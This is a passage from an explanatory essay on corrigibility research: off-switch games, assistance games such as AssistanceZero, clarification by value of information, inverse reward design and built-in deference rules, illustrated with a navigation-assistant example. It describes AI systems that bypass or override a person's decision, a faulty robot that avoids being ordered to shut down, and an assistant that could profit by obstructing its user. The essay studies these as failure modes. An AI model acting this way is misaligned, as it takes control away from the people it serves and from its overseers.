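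Over many rounds the robot may also propose long plans, which are harder to judge. The more mistakes it expects her to make, the more reason it has to ignore her. She could insist on approving one small step at a time, but a household robot that asked permission before touching each object would be useless. An optimal robot weighs the burden of a question against what it expects to learn. In the numerical example, waiting for a faultless person gains 0.9 when the robot is 70% sure of its plan and 0.15 when it is 95% sure. If each question lowers her reward by 0.2, the robot asks in the first case and goes ahead without asking in the second.

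Small steps can also be hard to judge, and a commenter on the post points out that nobody could evaluate the individual bits an AI sends over the internet. But Freedman and Gleave found the way their robots failed somewhat reassuring, because the robots tended to pause or look for more information and were unlikely to carry out the proposal the person had just rejected. An assistant that won't switch off when told to is still a problem, but a smaller one than an assistant that goes ahead with the rejected proposal.

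### When each side sees only part of the situation

Even a perfectly rational person may not get the final say if the AI knows something she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI helping someone delete files. Only she knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

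| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she can base her decision only on her version. On version 1 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses and the payoff is 0. On version 2 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over both versions is 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, it bypasses her half the time, but the average payoff for both of them rises to 1.75.

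Garber and colleagues show that a better-informed person can get less say. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if she knows only the first digit of her version, the AI always asks her. If she knows the full number, the best policy is for the AI to run one type of code without asking. This can happen because new information lets the pair coordinate in new ways, and the best of these may involve fewer questions. Giving the AI less information can also make it ask less.

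A simple remedy, when possible, is for the AI to tell the person everything it has observed, because it then loses nothing by always deferring to her. This supports the earlier suggestion that the navigation assistant should report the traffic and leave the choice to the driver. But being able to share only part of what it knows can make the AI defer less than if it could share nothing. The proofs also assume that the person is rational and that asking her has no downside.

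The robot may also go wrong because it doesn't know what the driver knows. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt give conditions under which a system built on cooperative IRL will shut down when it should. One is that the person never asks for a shutdown needlessly, and another is that the system knows what the person has observed. An assistant without a camera, for example, wouldn't know that the driver had just noticed the sunset.

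### Assistants that ask and accept corrections

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and removed the requirement that the person be rational, but the problems remained small. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the design. There are more than 10^400 possible designs, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. A neural network predicts the design and the player's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

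A simulated player working alone completed 71% of the house with 200 building actions. With the assistant, it completed 80% with 158. Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. The assistant also responded well to corrections. When it had built some walls too high, the player broke one block and it removed the others. It treated her action as information about the design, as we would want the navigation assistant to treat a request for the river road.

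That behaviour depended on a realistic model of the player. When the researchers modelled her as approximately optimal, the model predicted real people's actions badly and built 96–97% of the house in five minutes, while real people managed 42%. The best assistants were trained with a model that imitated recorded players and did some planning of its own. The researchers could record such data because they had assigned the designs and so knew what each player wanted. They also warn against the shortcut of rewarding the assistant only for its own contribution, because it could then gain by stopping the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

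*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to assistants that use language. The system keeps a short list of weighted guesses about what the user wants. Before acting, it simulates the answers she might give to a question and works out how much better it could then do. It asks only if that improvement is greater than a penalty for interrupting her.

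On a set of household tasks, this system satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than a version that always asked. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, it often calculated that asking would add nothing. Ordinary reasoning models adapted much less well, and asked fewer questions the more they reasoned. A language model played all the users, so the results are weak evidence of how real people would answer.

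Such a system leaves a choice to the user only if it is uncertain when it should be. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) asked three models that handle images and text to work out what a speaker was referring to, and told them to request clarification if they were uncertain. Even in this simple task, the models often failed to recognise their uncertainty or to ask a suitable question about it.

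### Caution when there is nobody to ask

Sometimes a system has to handle its uncertainty about the reward without human help. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) treats the reward an engineer writes down as evidence about what she wants, not as the goal itself. In the paper's test, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She doesn't mention lava because the map she has in mind contains none, but the robot then has to work on a map with lava.

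It asks how likely she would have been to write this reward if she really wanted something else:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces on the training map)

The training map has no lava, so her reward is equally consistent with any opinion she might have about lava. The robot therefore learns a good deal about her opinion of grass but remains unsure about her opinion of lava.

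Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself keep the robot out of the lava. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) notes that maximising expected reward over a posterior is the same as planning with the average reward. Suppose a short cut across the lava saves steps worth 5, and the robot thinks the reward for crossing lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so the robot expects to gain 5 from the short cut and takes it.

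| | Crossing costs 10 | No difference | Crossing is worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | −5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | −5 |
| Detour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises average reward takes the short cut, as it would if it were sure that lava was harmless, while one that maximises worst-case reward takes the detour. In the experiments, a robot using inverse reward design with cautious planning avoided the lava, even when it had no lava detector and had to work from raw observations.

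The assumption of approximate optimality remains, but it now applies to the engineer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explicitly assumes that she chooses a reward that approximately achieves what she wants on the training map. If she is wrong about the grass, the robot will confidently learn her mistake.

Caution can protect a person's choice, but only if the system measures risk against the right baseline. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes two ways to be cautious, planning for the worst case and comparing each situation with a baseline. The navigation assistant could combine them by taking the driver's request as the baseline and planning for the worst case relative to it. In the earlier example, a refusal could save her 8 minutes or leave her worse off by the equivalent of 10. An assistant that maximised the average outcome refused when it put the probability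 that she was wrong about the traffic at 70%. The cautious assistant would obey even at 99%, as long as it had not completely ruled out that she wants to see the river.

If the baseline is her usual route, the same caution leads the assistant to override her. Taking the river road might lose her 8 minutes compared with the motorway, so the assistant keeps her on the motorway. The cautious rule with the better baseline also has a drawback, because it obeys her just as readily when she is wrong about the traffic.

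### Keeping every reward that fits

A cautious assistant is only as good as its list of possible rewards, and a Boltzmann model can make a reward's probability negligible after a few choices. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid assigning probabilities at all. Like Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's alternative to the exponential formula, their method sets a limit, ε, on how far each person falls short of the best possible, and keeps every reward R that satisfies

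value of the best policy under R − value of her policy under R ≤ ε

With several demonstrators, they keep only the rewards that satisfy everyone's limit. Each new person can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

Suppose one road is better than the other by d, where d is at most 1. The driver took the motorway on nine evenings out of ten, so she loses 0.1 × d on average if the motorway is better and 0.9 × d if the river road is. If ε is 0.1, the set contains rewards that favour the motorway by up to 1 and rewards that favour the river road by up to about 0.11. An assistant that refuses a request only if refusing is harmless under every reward in the set would therefore have to take the river road if she asked for it.

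Kim and colleagues designed the method to learn from people who are each good at something different. They tested it on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one shortcut. Under the inferred reward, the truly best route had a shortfall of 0.39 with one demonstrator and 0.04 with 20. With a maximum entropy method, the shortfall stayed at about 0.55 because that method rewarded whatever the demonstrators did most often. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made errors with the rest. A reward model trained by the new method scored a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

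This is good evidence that a system can learn from people's strengths without copying their errors, but it is less clear whether the system would respect their choices. Someone has to supply ε, and if it is too small, the set excludes what the person wants. Kim and colleagues adjust ε when the right value is unknown. They then select the one reward in the set that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline, such as random behaviour. For the driver, that is the reward under which the motorway is better by 1, so an assistant that acted on it would refuse her again.

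The method also assumes that everyone shares one true reward. If we add the neighbour who always takes the river road, with the same ε, the rewards that satisfy both limits favour the motorway by at most 0.1 or the river road by at most 0.11. The system would infer that the choice of road hardly matters, even though each person may care about it a great deal.

### Building the deference in

If engineers can't rely on a system's uncertainty about the reward, they can make it obey certain orders regardless of what it has inferred. Carey adds such a rule to the robot with the one-in-ten chance of a sign error, so that it always shuts down when ordered to. The person can now order the safe action and then order a shutdown, which stops the robot if it is faulty. She gets 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, so she averages 0.9. Without the rule, she could expect only a loss.

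The rule fails if a faulty robot can avoid the situation in which she orders it to shut down, because it will do so if it expects the order. Carey considers giving the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then it shuts down even when it is working properly, and she gains nothing. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would have received by continuing, the rule works when avoiding the order has a small disadvantage for the robot, but fails when avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

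*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single reward with a small set of separate utilities, and proves that these guarantee deference in Garber and colleagues' version of the game. Its formal model includes a test of whether the off switch still works, which checks that the AI shuts down if it waits and the person chooses "off". With these utilities, deference no longer depends on the AI being unsure what people want.

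For the navigation assistant, the equivalent rule is to take whichever road the driver asks for. The rule doesn't depend on an estimate of how often she makes mistakes, and it still applies in full after nine evenings on the motorway. But she must have the chance to ask, so the rule would be of little use if the car joined the motorway before telling her she had a choice.
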